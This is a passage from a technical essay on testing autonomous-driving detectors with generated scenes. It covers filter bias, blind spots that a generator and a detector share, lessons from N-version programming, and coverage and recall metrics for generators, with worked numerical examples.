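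Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator makes 100,000 images of common scenes, 1,000 of rare scenes and 10,000 garbled images. The detector fails on 0.1% of the common scenes and 20% of the rare ones, and half of the garbled images count as failures. The filter gives each image a strangeness score. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the average is 0 for common scenes, 2 for rare scenes and 3 for garbled images. A strict filter rejects scores above 1.64, and a loose one rejects scores above 3.

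| Kind of image | Failures, no filter | Strict filter accepts | Failures left | Loose filter accepts | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenes | 100 | 95% | 95 | 99.9% | 100 |
| Rare scenes | 200 | 36% | 72 | 84% | 168 |
| Garbled images | 5,000 | 9% | 450 | 50% | 2,500 |
| All | 5,300 | | 617 | | 2,768 |

The strict filter makes the list usable by cutting it from 5,300 reports to 617 and raising the share of genuine failures from 6% to 27%. But it discards 128 of the 200 rare-scene failures, compared with only 5 of the 100 common ones. It also lowers the measured failure rate on valid images from 0.30% to 0.18%, so the detector looks safer than it is. The loose filter keeps most of the rare failures but leaves more than four times as many reports to check.

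The example may make the filter look better than it is, because it assumes the detector fails equally often on rare scenes that pass the filter and rare scenes that don't. The strangest rare scenes are probably also the hardest for detectors.

Ren and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to label each video clean or faulty. They instruct it to look for faults such as disappearing objects and distorted shapes, but to accept minor imperfections. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend directly on similarity to the driving data. But the model could mistake a pedestrian walking behind a van for a disappearing object, or a cyclist carrying a wardrobe for a distorted shape. The filter discarded only 3% of the videos, but if one video in a thousand showed an overturned lorry, that 3% could have included all of them.

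The starting check also acts as a filter, because it drops any first image that the model under test misclassifies. In the benchmark, it removed 27 of the 100 pizza images that the diffusion model made. Some of these were surely bad pictures, but the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet is only 75%, so others were probably good pictures of pizza that it failed to recognise, the kind of failure the test was meant to find.

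Filters also remove data before training. The *HelloWorld* developers first removed 53,441 clips (2.8%) with fog on the lens or glare, then kept every remaining clip with a rare tag, such as animals or standing water. Removing unclear clips is an understandable way to avoid blurry output, but glare is a real driving condition, and a bright sky was the background in the fatal Tesla crash that Song and colleagues mention. A generator trained without such clips will probably produce few such scenes.

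The easiest safeguard is to keep the rejected images and have people check a sample. In the invented example, the strict filter rejects 4,683 reported failures, of which 133 are genuine. A person who checks 100 of them at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one genuine failure. If they find one, they can loosen the filter for that kind of scene.

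## Blind spots shared by a generator and a detector trained on the same data

Controls, compression and filters can remove any rare scene from a test. The loss matters most when the detector also handles such scenes badly, as with the overturned lorries in the example with four kinds of scene. These shared blind spots are probably much more common than chance alone would make them, because engineers often train the generator and the detector on the same recordings.

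### What a missing kind of scene costs

Let p_k be the share of scene kind k in real driving, q_k its share of the generated scenes, and m_k the detector's miss rate on it. The real failure rate is the sum of p_k m_k over all kinds, and the failure rate on generated scenes is the sum of q_k m_k. The difference is

real rate − generated rate = Σ (p_k − q_k) · m_k.

The term p_k − q_k is the generator's shortfall for that kind. In the example with four scene kinds, the shortfalls have these effects:

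| Scene kind | Shortfall | Detector misses | Missing failures per 10,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrians at night | 0.003 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Cyclists with large loads | 0.006 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Overturned lorries | 0.001 | 50% | 5.0 |
| All | 0 | | 8.3 |

Overturned lorries have the smallest shortfall of the three rare kinds but account for most of the gap. If the detector never missed one, the gap would be 3.3 per 10,000, although the generator would still produce none.

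The shortfalls always add up to zero, because the real shares and the generated shares each add up to 1. A detector that failed on 0.135% of every kind of scene would therefore have no gap. Its real failure rate would be 1.35 per 1,000 scenes, as in the original example, and tests on generated scenes would give the same rate.

The general condition is easier to see with the relative shortfall s_k = 1 − q_k/p_k, the fraction of a kind's real share that the generator leaves out. It is 1 for lorries, 0.67 for loaded cyclists, 0.075 for pedestrians at night and about −0.01 for ordinary traffic. Averaged over real scenes it is zero, so the gap equals a covariance:

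real rate − generated rate = Σ p_k · s_k · m_k = Cov(s, m).

The gap is the detector's true miss rate minus its miss rate on generated scenes. If the generator's shortfalls are unrelated to the detector's miss rates, the gap is zero. If the generator leaves out scenes the detector misses, the gap is positive and the detector looks safer than it is. If the generator produces too many difficult scenes, the gap is negative and the detector looks worse than it is.

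All this assumes that the detector misses a generated cyclist as often as a real one of the same kind. If its miss rate on generated images is m′_k, the gap has a second part:

real rate − generated rate = Σ (p_k − q_k) · m_k + Σ q_k · (m_k − m′_k).

Suppose the generator only draws loads like those in its training recordings, and the detector misses 2% of the generated cyclists instead of 5%. The second part then adds 0.003 × 0.03, or 0.9 per 10,000, and the gap grows to 9.2 per 10,000. Dividing cyclists into those with familiar and unfamiliar loads would move this 0.9 into the first part, so it is the same problem with finer categories.

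### The same recordings and the same labels

The simplest reason for a positive covariance is that both networks were trained on too few examples. A detector's training loss averages over labelled objects and a diffusion model's averages over images, so a class with 49 boxes, like ambulances in nuScenes, has very little influence on either network. Many published driving generators and detectors were trained on nuScenes, usually with the standard split of 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation.

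The case of tree-hauling trucks at Meituan is close to a direct observation of a shared blind spot, but it covers only one kind of object, which the team chose because it was a known problem.

A generator and a detector can also share a blind spot for reasons other than rarity. People can be hard to draw even when they are common in the training images, as with the church generator, and being small or partly hidden also makes them hard to detect.

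Shared labels are another source of common blind spots. The nuScenes detection benchmark merges 14 of the 23 labelled classes into ten and ignores the other nine, which include animals, wheelchairs, ambulances and debris. If a team uses the ten standard classes for both networks, the detector never reports a wheelchair and the generator has no box class for requesting one. Wheelchair users then appear in generated streets only by chance, and missing one does not affect the detector's score.

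Annotation rules can also create shared blind spots. The nuScenes annotators drew a box around an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A distant pedestrian whom both sensors missed has no box, so the detector is trained to treat the pedestrian as background. The generator may learn to draw such pedestrians where the control input has none. When it does, the detector ignores the pedestrian, the label doesn't include one, and the test counts as a pass.

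### The same pretrained encoders

A generator and a detector can share a network even if their teams use separate recordings. Many generators and detectors are built on encoders that someone else trained on web data. An encoder turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called features, that later layers use. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, processes its prompts with the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, and some detectors use CLIP's image half. Some newer methods also train a diffusion model to reproduce the features of a pretrained image encoder.

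If the encoder gives a person in a wheelchair and a person on a bench nearly the same features, the detector has little information to tell them apart, and a generator trained to match those features gets little training signal to draw them differently. It is unclear how much this contributes to shared blind spots in driving, since both networks later train on road scenes and can learn distinctions that the encoder lacks. They are least likely to learn these distinctions for objects that rarely appear in those scenes.

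### Choosing a generator by a detector's score

To test whether a generator trained on nuScenes draws what the boxes specify, developers commonly have it redraw the validation scenes from their maps and boxes. They then run a detector, also trained on nuScenes, on the redrawn scenes and report its score. They treat a higher score as better, which can reward a generator for drawing what the detector already recognizes.

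Suppose the validation scenes contain 100 trucks, 10 of them with unusual loads. On real images, the detector finds 90% of the ordinary trucks and 50% of the unusual ones, or 81 + 5 = 86 trucks. If a generator draws every truck faithfully, the detector also finds 86 in its images. If a generator turns every unusual truck into an ordinary one, the detector finds 90, so this generator scores higher even though its images can't be used to test the detector on unusual trucks.

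It would be better to prefer the generator whose score is closest to the score on real images, comparing each kind of object separately. A generator can also lower the score to that level by drawing blurred trucks, so someone still has to look at the images. Validity filters that rely on a detector have the same bias, since they discard the images on which that detector finds nothing.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

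Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program selects the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a million. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other by running both on many inputs and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree.

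In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

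Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs from different universities failed many of the same tests. In the million tests, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one Californian program failed 936 times. The Californian program failed every test that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

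The shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the written specification.

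Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 programs from different combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Annotation rules shared by a generator and a detector resemble a shared specification, because developing the programs or models separately doesn't correct gaps in what they share.

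Diversity still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report a similar benefit from the original experiment, where groups of three were about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. But they also note that some groups did worse than some single programs. An average benefit from diversity therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular combination will be more reliable, and this also applies to a particular generator and detector.

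### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Once x is fixed, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

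P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is the excess over that probability, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other version more likely to fail.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five inputs. One makes up 99% of use, and no version fails on it. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of versions fail on each. A single version fails with probability 0.0058, so if versions failed independently, two would both fail with probability 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

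If the two versions come from different development processes, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance in the calculation. The shortfall identity has the same form, with the generator's relative shortfall and the detector's miss rate in place of the two difficulties. Because a variance can't be negative, two versions from the same process never fail together less often, on average, than independent versions would. Versions from different processes can fail together less often than that, since the covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easier for the other.

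If some scenes are hard for every neural network, a generator and a detector would have related weaknesses even with no common data, labels or encoder. Most of the available measurements of how much difficulty is shared across networks come from image classifiers.

### Which errors vision models share

*Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, that differed in their design or training. All 13 classified the same 48.2% of the ImageNet test images correctly and got the same 14.3% wrong. If the errors were independent and every image equally hard, 13 models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on only about one image in 8,000.

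To compare models of different accuracy, researchers use error consistency. It takes the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 80% of images would by chance be both right or both wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of them. If they agree in this way on 84%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means the models err on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured κ for standard ImageNet classifiers and found high consistency between networks with very different architectures.

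Training data seem to affect a network's errors more than its architecture does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the same network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains the same photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings. Their errors were less similar than those of two different architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. One likely reason is that a dataset contains shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object, and any sufficiently flexible network learns them.

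*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 ImageNet classifiers and restricted most comparisons to models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in quality wouldn't distort the result. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it more and more. Errors overlapped most when only the random starting weights differed. The overlap fell with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and was smallest for models trained on other large datasets.

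The differences depended on subject matter. A version of CLIP trained on web images did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Combining ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with a web-trained model (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%. However, the models trained on other data often also had a different training objective, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the data alone.

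This evidence supports training the generator and detector on separate data, but only indirectly, because all these models recognise objects. Omitting a kind of scene from a generator's output is a different sort of error from mislabelling a photograph.

Wiles and colleagues measured error consistency on generated images that had made a classifier fail. It was between 47% and 65% among four vision transformers that differed only in size or in how finely they divide the image, and 6% to 10% between those four and the least similar network in the comparison. A second detector used to score or filter generated images will tend to share the mistakes of the detector under test if the two are closely similar, so a less similar one is the better choice.

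### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment could measure the shared blind spot directly by withholding one object class from the training data of the generator, the detector, both or neither. Buses would be a good choice because they are common enough to leave plenty of real test images.

1. The researchers prepare two training sets of equal size, one with buses and one without. They remove whole scenes that contain a bus, because removing only the boxes would teach the detector that buses are background.
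2. They train a generator and a detector on each set. The detectors have a single "vehicle" class, so that a miss means an undetected vehicle and not just a missing label.
3. They pair each generator with each detector, and measure the detector's failure rate on the generated scenes and on real scenes that neither network has trained on.
4. They compare the gap between the two rates across the four pairs.

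The identity predicts the result if the networks behave in the simplest way. Suppose buses appear in 2% of real scenes. A detector trained on buses fails on 5% of those scenes, one trained without them fails on 60%, and each fails on 1% of all other scenes. A generator trained without buses never draws one and is otherwise accurate.

| Which network trained on buses | Real failures per 1,000 scenes | Generated failures per 1,000 scenes | Gap |
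|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Generator only | 21.8 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Detector only | 10.8 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 21.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

The generator is equally incomplete in the last two rows, but the gap is nearly 15 times as large when the detector's training has the same omission. When only the generator has trained on buses, the test exposes the detector's weakness.

Real networks probably wouldn't follow the table exactly. A generator pretrained on web video has seen many buses and may still draw them, and a detector with a pretrained encoder may still notice them. Running the experiment with and without pretraining would measure how much of the shared blind spot comes from the recordings and how much pretraining removes or adds. Keeping 1% or 10% of the bus scenes would show how quickly the gap closes as examples are added back. The researchers would also need several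 training runs per pair and several classes, because one class could be unusual.

A simpler version needs no new training. For an existing generator and detector, a tester can measure by what fraction each labelled class is underrepresented in generated scenes relative to real ones, and compare this shortfall with the detector's miss rate for that class. A positive relation across classes would be a warning of shared blind spots, but it wouldn't show which common cause is responsible, and the test covers only labelled classes.

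### Data from elsewhere

Training the generator on recordings that the detector wasn't trained on, for instance from another city or another company's fleet, can reduce their shared blind spots, but only if those recordings add to the total data. Splitting one log between the two networks doesn't reduce the number of events missing from both training sets, since any such event was missing from the whole log.

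Additional recordings help most with moderately rare events. For an event that occurs in one scene in a thousand, a second log of 1,000 scenes cuts the chance that neither network has seen it from 37% to about 14%. For an event that occurs once in ten million scenes, a second log of a million scenes only cuts that chance from 90% to 82%. Separate fleets also share the survivorship bias that keeps crashes out of the logs.

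A company that holds back recordings to train its generator has less data to train its detector, just as it does when it holds back an ordinary test set. Training the generator on recordings from another city can also introduce scenes outside the scope of the test. For example, a generator trained only on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes would show traffic driving on the left, which is wrong for a car in Boston.

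A detector from a different supplier is not necessarily a more independent check. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in programs and had AI agents test them. An agent that started without the builder's working notes found more faults than the builder's own tests did, but using an agent from another company brought no further improvement. The study is small and concerns software tests, but it suggests asking what two systems have in common before asking who made them.

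Web-scale pretraining, as in Waymo's World Model, adds much more varied data than another fleet could. The classifier comparisons suggest that such data changes a model's weaknesses as well as reducing them. The advantage shrinks if the detector was pretrained on the same web images, which is a reason to consider the detector's pretraining when choosing the generator's.

Hand-built simulators such as CARLA don't rely on the recordings. An engineer can put a lorry on its side because an artist has modelled one, even if the fleet has met few lorries. The gaps are whatever the engineers didn't think of or had no time to model, and there is less reason to expect these to match the detector's weaknesses, unless the same people also drew up the detector's class list.

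However, rendered images look artificial, and a detector may fail on them for that reason alone. In the extended identity, such failures raise m′_k above m_k and make the second part negative, which can cancel a positive first part. A simulator with slightly implausible pedestrians and no overturned lorries could produce the same failure rate as real driving, so matching rates are not evidence of good coverage.

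### Several simulators at once

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for failures in two simulators at once, varying the shape of the road to test three lane-keeping systems. Each candidate road received one score per simulator for how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, a penalty if the simulators disagreed, and a bonus for differing from earlier roads. A road counted as a failure only if the car left its lane in both simulators.

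A sample of the roads was driven five times in a third simulator to check the failures. A failure counted as valid if the car left its lane every time. On average, 70% of the failures from the joint search were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An earlier method, which searches two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, reached 65%.

The method mainly removes false failures. Searches in a single simulator generally found more failures in total, though many were invalid. The joint search excludes failures that only one of the simulators can reproduce, and some of these may be real.

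The setup also has shared blind spots. To make results comparable, Sorokin and colleagues gave all three simulators an asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather, so none of them covers night or rain. The lane-keeping systems were also trained, wholly or partly, on images from these simulators.

A tester who worries about missed failures should keep every failure that appears in at least one simulator, rather than only those that appear in both. Suppose each of two simulators can reproduce 60% of a car's real failures. If the two sets are independent, 36% of the failures appear in both simulators and 84% in at least one. If both simulators reproduce the same 60%, both rules find only that 60%. Keeping every failure also produces more false alarms, which someone has to check against real recordings or human judgement.

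### Retraining on the failures that a search finds

Engineers usually repair a detector by adding the failures they found to its training data. When the tests are generated, this makes the remaining failures harder to find. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the same trade-off for programs that run side by side. Testing and correcting them makes each one more reliable but may make them less diverse.

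In the example with four scene kinds, the detector has 13.5 real failures per 10,000 scenes, and the generator can express 5.2 of them. If retraining on generated images removes every miss on night-time pedestrians and loaded cyclists but changes nothing for lorries, the detector's real failures fall to 5.0 per 10,000. The remaining failures all involve overturned lorries, and the failure rate on generated scenes is zero. The share of real failures that the generator misses therefore rises from 61% to 100%.

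One precaution is to test the detector on images from a second generator, trained on other data, and to keep those images out of the detector's training set. The detector's failure rate on them can then reveal weaknesses that the first generator cannot express.

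## Measuring what a generator can produce

A second generator helps most if it covers kinds of scenes that the first one leaves out. To check this, a tester has to measure what each generator can produce. Most measures compare generated images with real ones.

### Recall and coverage

The two best-known scores are recall and coverage. Both start with N real images and M generated ones. An encoder maps each image to a point in a feature space, where similar images lie close together. A program then draws a ball around a point, reaching as far as its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, where k is small, often 5.

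Write r_i for the real points, g_j for the generated points and B(·) for the ball around a point. Then

recall = (number of r_i that lie in B(g_j) for at least one j) / N,

coverage = (number of r_i whose ball B(r_i) contains at least one g_j) / N.

Recall and coverage both measure the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, and the best score is 1. Recall uses balls around the generated images, and coverage uses balls around the real ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed coverage because outliers distort recall, and recall can fail to show that two distributions are identical.

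A small invented example with one feature and k = 1 shows the difference. The real images are four day scenes, with feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two night scenes, with values 10 and 11. The generator produces day scenes at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 and never produces a night scene.

| Real images | Generated images | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 67% | 67% |
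| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and a garbled image at 15 | 100% | 67% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and a garbled image at 15 | 100% | 100% |

The garbled image lies far from all other generated images, so its ball has a radius of 11.5 and contains both night scenes. Recall rises to 100% although the generator still produces only day scenes. Coverage stays at 67% because the balls around the two night scenes have a radius of only 1, too small to reach the garbled image.

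The last row has only one real night scene. Its nearest real neighbour is the day scene at 4, so its ball has a radius of 6 and includes the garbled image. The same can happen at k = 5 whenever a kind of scene has five or fewer real images, because the ball then has to extend to an image of another kind. Coverage is therefore least reliable for the rarest kinds.

### What happens to the scores when a kind disappears

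Recall and coverage also take little account of how often the generator produces something. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*. They generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit from 0 to 9, then gave each image of the digits 1 to 9 a fixed probability of being replaced with a new image of a 0. At a probability of 0, all ten digits were equally common, and at 1, only zeros remained.

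Standard recall and precision, the matching score for realism, did not change until the probability reached 1. At a probability of 0.99, the set would contain about 10 images of each digit from 1 to 9 and more than 9,900 zeros, yet recall would still be unchanged. Both scores compare only the supports, and a digit stays in the support as long as the generator sometimes draws it. A tester who relied on recall would get no warning until long after the search had stopped finding the rare kind.

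Alaa and colleagues proposed a score that does respond, β-recall. It is the share R_β of real images that lie in the smallest region holding a fraction β of the generator's output. If the generator matches the real data, R_β equals β at every level. The summary score

1 − 2 ∫ |R_β − β| dβ, with β running from 0 to 1,

is then 1, and in the digit experiment it fell as the zeros took over.

Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, simulated generators with CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving out zero to eight of the ten classes. They then checked how much of each class was present according to the scores. Recall badly overestimated the share of a missing class. Coverage did better, but it also overestimated the share when several classes were missing.

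Ravuri and colleagues' method identifies which kinds of image a generator is missing. It starts with equal weights on the real test images and changes them as little as possible to make the weighted average of the real features equal the average of the generated ones. Suppose a feature is 1 for night scenes and 0 for day scenes, and 10% of the real images show night. If the feature averages 0.05 over the generated images, the total weight of the real night images must fall from 0.10 to 0.05. If the generator never draws night, their weight falls to zero. The tester can then look at the real images with zero weight, which is much more useful than a single number. The method needs features that separate the missing kind of image from mixtures of the other kinds. The researchers got similar results with two different encoders.

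### Small kinds and noisy scores

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, changed coverage so that it responds to amounts. Instead of checking whether a real image's ball contains any generated image, they count the generated images in it, up to k:

(1/N) · Σ min(number of g_j in B(r_i) / k, 1).

Clipped Coverage is the result rescaled so that the score is 1 − x when a share x of the generated images is useless and the rest match the real data.

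In one test, Salvy and colleagues examined a rare kind of image that the generator leaves out. The real and generated sets each held 20,000 CIFAR-10 images from eight classes, and the researchers gradually added trucks to the real set only. The score fell as the number of trucks grew. The paper's text puts the smallest detectable group at 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one image. This is probably a mistake, because the figure caption gives upper limits of 0.0125% and 0.125% for the two halves of the test, or about 2.5 and 25 trucks, which fits the rest of the set-up.

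Leaving out even 25 trucks would lower the score by only about 0.001, if the score falls in proportion. Salvy and colleagues also measured how much Clipped Coverage varies between repeated runs. With 50,000 images the standard deviation was just under 0.01, and it shrank with the square root of the number of images. For 20,000 images that implies about 0.015, more than ten times the effect of the missing trucks. Their test could still show a decline, presumably because the other images stayed the same while the trucks were added. A tester with one generator and one score can't make that comparison, and would need roughly ten million images to push the noise well below 0.001.

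An average score can also improve when a generator becomes less useful for finding rare failures. Salvy and colleagues scored StyleGAN's bedroom images at several levels of truncation, a setting whose lower values of ψ pull images towards the typical. Clipped Coverage rose as ψ fell from 1.0 to 0.7, because common kinds of bedroom that had been thinly covered became fully covered. It dropped only at 0.5, when many real images no longer had any generated image nearby.

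The same calculation is more useful if the tester keeps the score of every real image and averages the scores within each kind of scene. If a reference set contains 200 overturned lorries and 190 of them have no generated image nearby, the tester can see that the generated images miss most of the overturned lorries, which an overall score of 0.7 would not reveal.

### The encoder and the reference images

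Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current scores for realism and diversity are flawed. They collected failures that earlier papers had reported, turned them into simple tests with known correct answers, and ran six pairs of scores on all of them. Every score failed many tests. In one test, the real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and match in many others. In another, the real data have two clusters and the generated data form one wide cluster that covers both. Räisä and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into scores and less into models, and that people who use the current scores must know where each one fails.

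The evidence supports this strong position. When Salvy and colleagues ran the same tests on their new score, Clipped Coverage, it passed about half of the criteria. They dispute some of the failures, and their objection is reasonable in the case where the score reached 0.947 and the test required 0.95. But Clipped Coverage and the six older diversity scores all fail the test in which only one dimension differs. That test resembles the overturned lorry problem, where the road, sky and buildings are normal and only one object differs. These tests use artificial data with simple shapes, so they show that a score can fail but not how often it does so on street scenes.

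All of these scores also inherit the weaknesses of the encoder. If the encoder gives a lorry on its side nearly the same features as a lorry on its wheels, a generated upright lorry counts as covering a real overturned one. Small objects are especially easy to lose, because encoders often shrink the image first. Shrinking a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 224 reduces a pedestrian 10 pixels tall to less than 2. Salvy and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and describe the choice of encoder as an open question.

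A tester can check the encoder before trusting the score. Using real images of the rare kind and of the most similar common kind, the tester measures whether the nearest neighbours of the rare images are mostly rare images too. If they aren't, the coverage score for that kind means little. Cropping the image around each labelled object before encoding it should help with small objects.

No encoder can make up for a gap in the reference images. Both formulas average over the N real images, so a generator's score doesn't drop if it never draws a kind of scene that is missing from those images. Holding out part of the generator's own driving log as a reference set doesn't solve this, since the held-out part probably has the same gaps as the rest. The Good-Turing estimate can indicate how much of ordinary driving the reference set lacks, but not which scenes are missing.

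### Near-duplicates in a batch

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test that needs no reference images. It relies on the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator can produce N different images, all equally likely, a batch of s images contains a repeat with a probability of about

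1 − exp(−s² / 2N).

This reaches 50% when s is a little larger than the square root of N. So the size of the batch in which repeats start to appear gives an estimate of N:

1. The tester generates s images.
2. A program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. A person looks at these pairs and decides whether any of them are near-duplicates.
4. The tester repeats this with new batches. If about half of them contain a near-duplicate, the generator's support is roughly s² images.

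Arora and Zhang tried this on GANs that generate celebrity faces. With a standard GAN, a batch of about 400 images had an even chance of containing two nearly identical faces. This suggests that the GAN could produce about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. A GAN with a modified design needed batches of about 1,000 to reach the same chance, which suggests about a million faces.

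They also tested a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, one class at a time. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 aeroplanes, 100 trucks and only 50 cars. For cars, that implies the generator could produce about 2,500 different images, half as many as the 5,000 car photographs in the training set. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generator hadn't simply memorised its data.

The test can underestimate the support of an uneven generator. If one image makes up 10% of the output and the rest is extremely varied, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that image twice, and the rule would give a support of about 400. Arora and Zhang fairly argue that such a generator has a problem anyway. Blurry images are a harder problem, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same thing. On bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise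 pattern. These corrupted images made up about 5% of the output.

The birthday test estimates how many different images a generator can produce, but not what they show. A generator could produce a billion different streets, all in daylight. In driving tests, the test is more useful on a narrow request. A tester could ask for a cyclist with a large load, keep the map and the boxes fixed, and crop the images to the cyclist. If batches of 30 regularly contained near-duplicates, the generator could produce only about 900 such cyclists, and a search that drew 20,000 would mostly repeat them. Running the test on a distilled model and its slower teacher would also show how much variety distillation removed.

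### Recapturing known failures

None of these scores involves the detector, so a missing shop front counts the same as a missing pedestrian. A tester who mainly wants to know which failures the generator can express can start from real failures. This resembles how ecologists estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up again.

1. The tester collects real images on which the detector fails, from recordings that the generator has not trained on.
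2. For each one, a program finds the closest reproduction that the generator can make.
3. The detector runs on each reproduction.
4. A person confirms that the object is still there and still recognisable. The tester counts a failure as surviving if it is and the detector still misses it.

In step 2, the program can give the generator the real scene's map, boxes and description, then adjust the latent input until the output matches the real image as closely as possible. For a GAN, layer inversion provides a good starting point. The program should choose the reproduction by similarity alone, before the detector runs on any candidate. If it kept whichever version made the detector fail, it would find failures unrelated to the real image.

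The search also has to stay near latent inputs that the generator would plausibly sample. A diffusion model's latent input has as many numbers as the compressed image, so an unrestricted search could reproduce almost any picture, which would only show that the decoder can render the scene. The penalties that Seo and colleagues used for steering keep the search near plausible inputs. As with steering, success shows that the generator can produce a failure, but not how often it does.

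If all n failures survive, the 95% upper limit on the share of failures lost is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Real failures collected | Lost | 95% upper limit on the share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The limit applies only to the kinds of failure that the tester collected, so sixty missed pedestrians at night provide no information about overturned lorries. The failures also have to be separate events, not successive frames of the same event.

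Reproductions have faults of their own, and these can make the detector fail for a new reason. The tester should therefore also reproduce images on which the detector succeeded. If a share a of those turn into failures, and a share f of the original failures still fail, the share that really survived is about

u = (f − a) / (1 − a),

assuming that the faults strike both groups equally. Suppose 48 of 60 failures remain, so f = 0.8. With a = 0.1, about 78% survived, and with a = 0.5, only 60%. The 4.9% limit holds only if a is close to zero.

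In the example with four scene kinds, leaving out the overturned lorries lowers a well-behaved coverage score by only about 0.001. But a random sample of 60 real failures would include about 22 involving overturned lorries, and the generator could reproduce none of them. Most of the work is finding the failures. At 1.35 failures per 1,000 scenes, collecting 60 takes about 44,000 labelled real scenes, and the labels have to include the objects that the detector misses.

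### Similar success rates with different failures

A system can fail equally often on generated and real scenes but in different ways, as with the simulator that had implausible pedestrians and no lorries, so the simpler method of comparing overall failure rates can miss the difference. Researchers have measured this with robot arms. The benchmark *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how robots fail in world models as well as how often.

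In the study's largest part, five control programs each attempted 20 tasks, 50 times per task, in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The programs then started from the same scenes in seven world models, which generated what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also marked the stage at which it happened.

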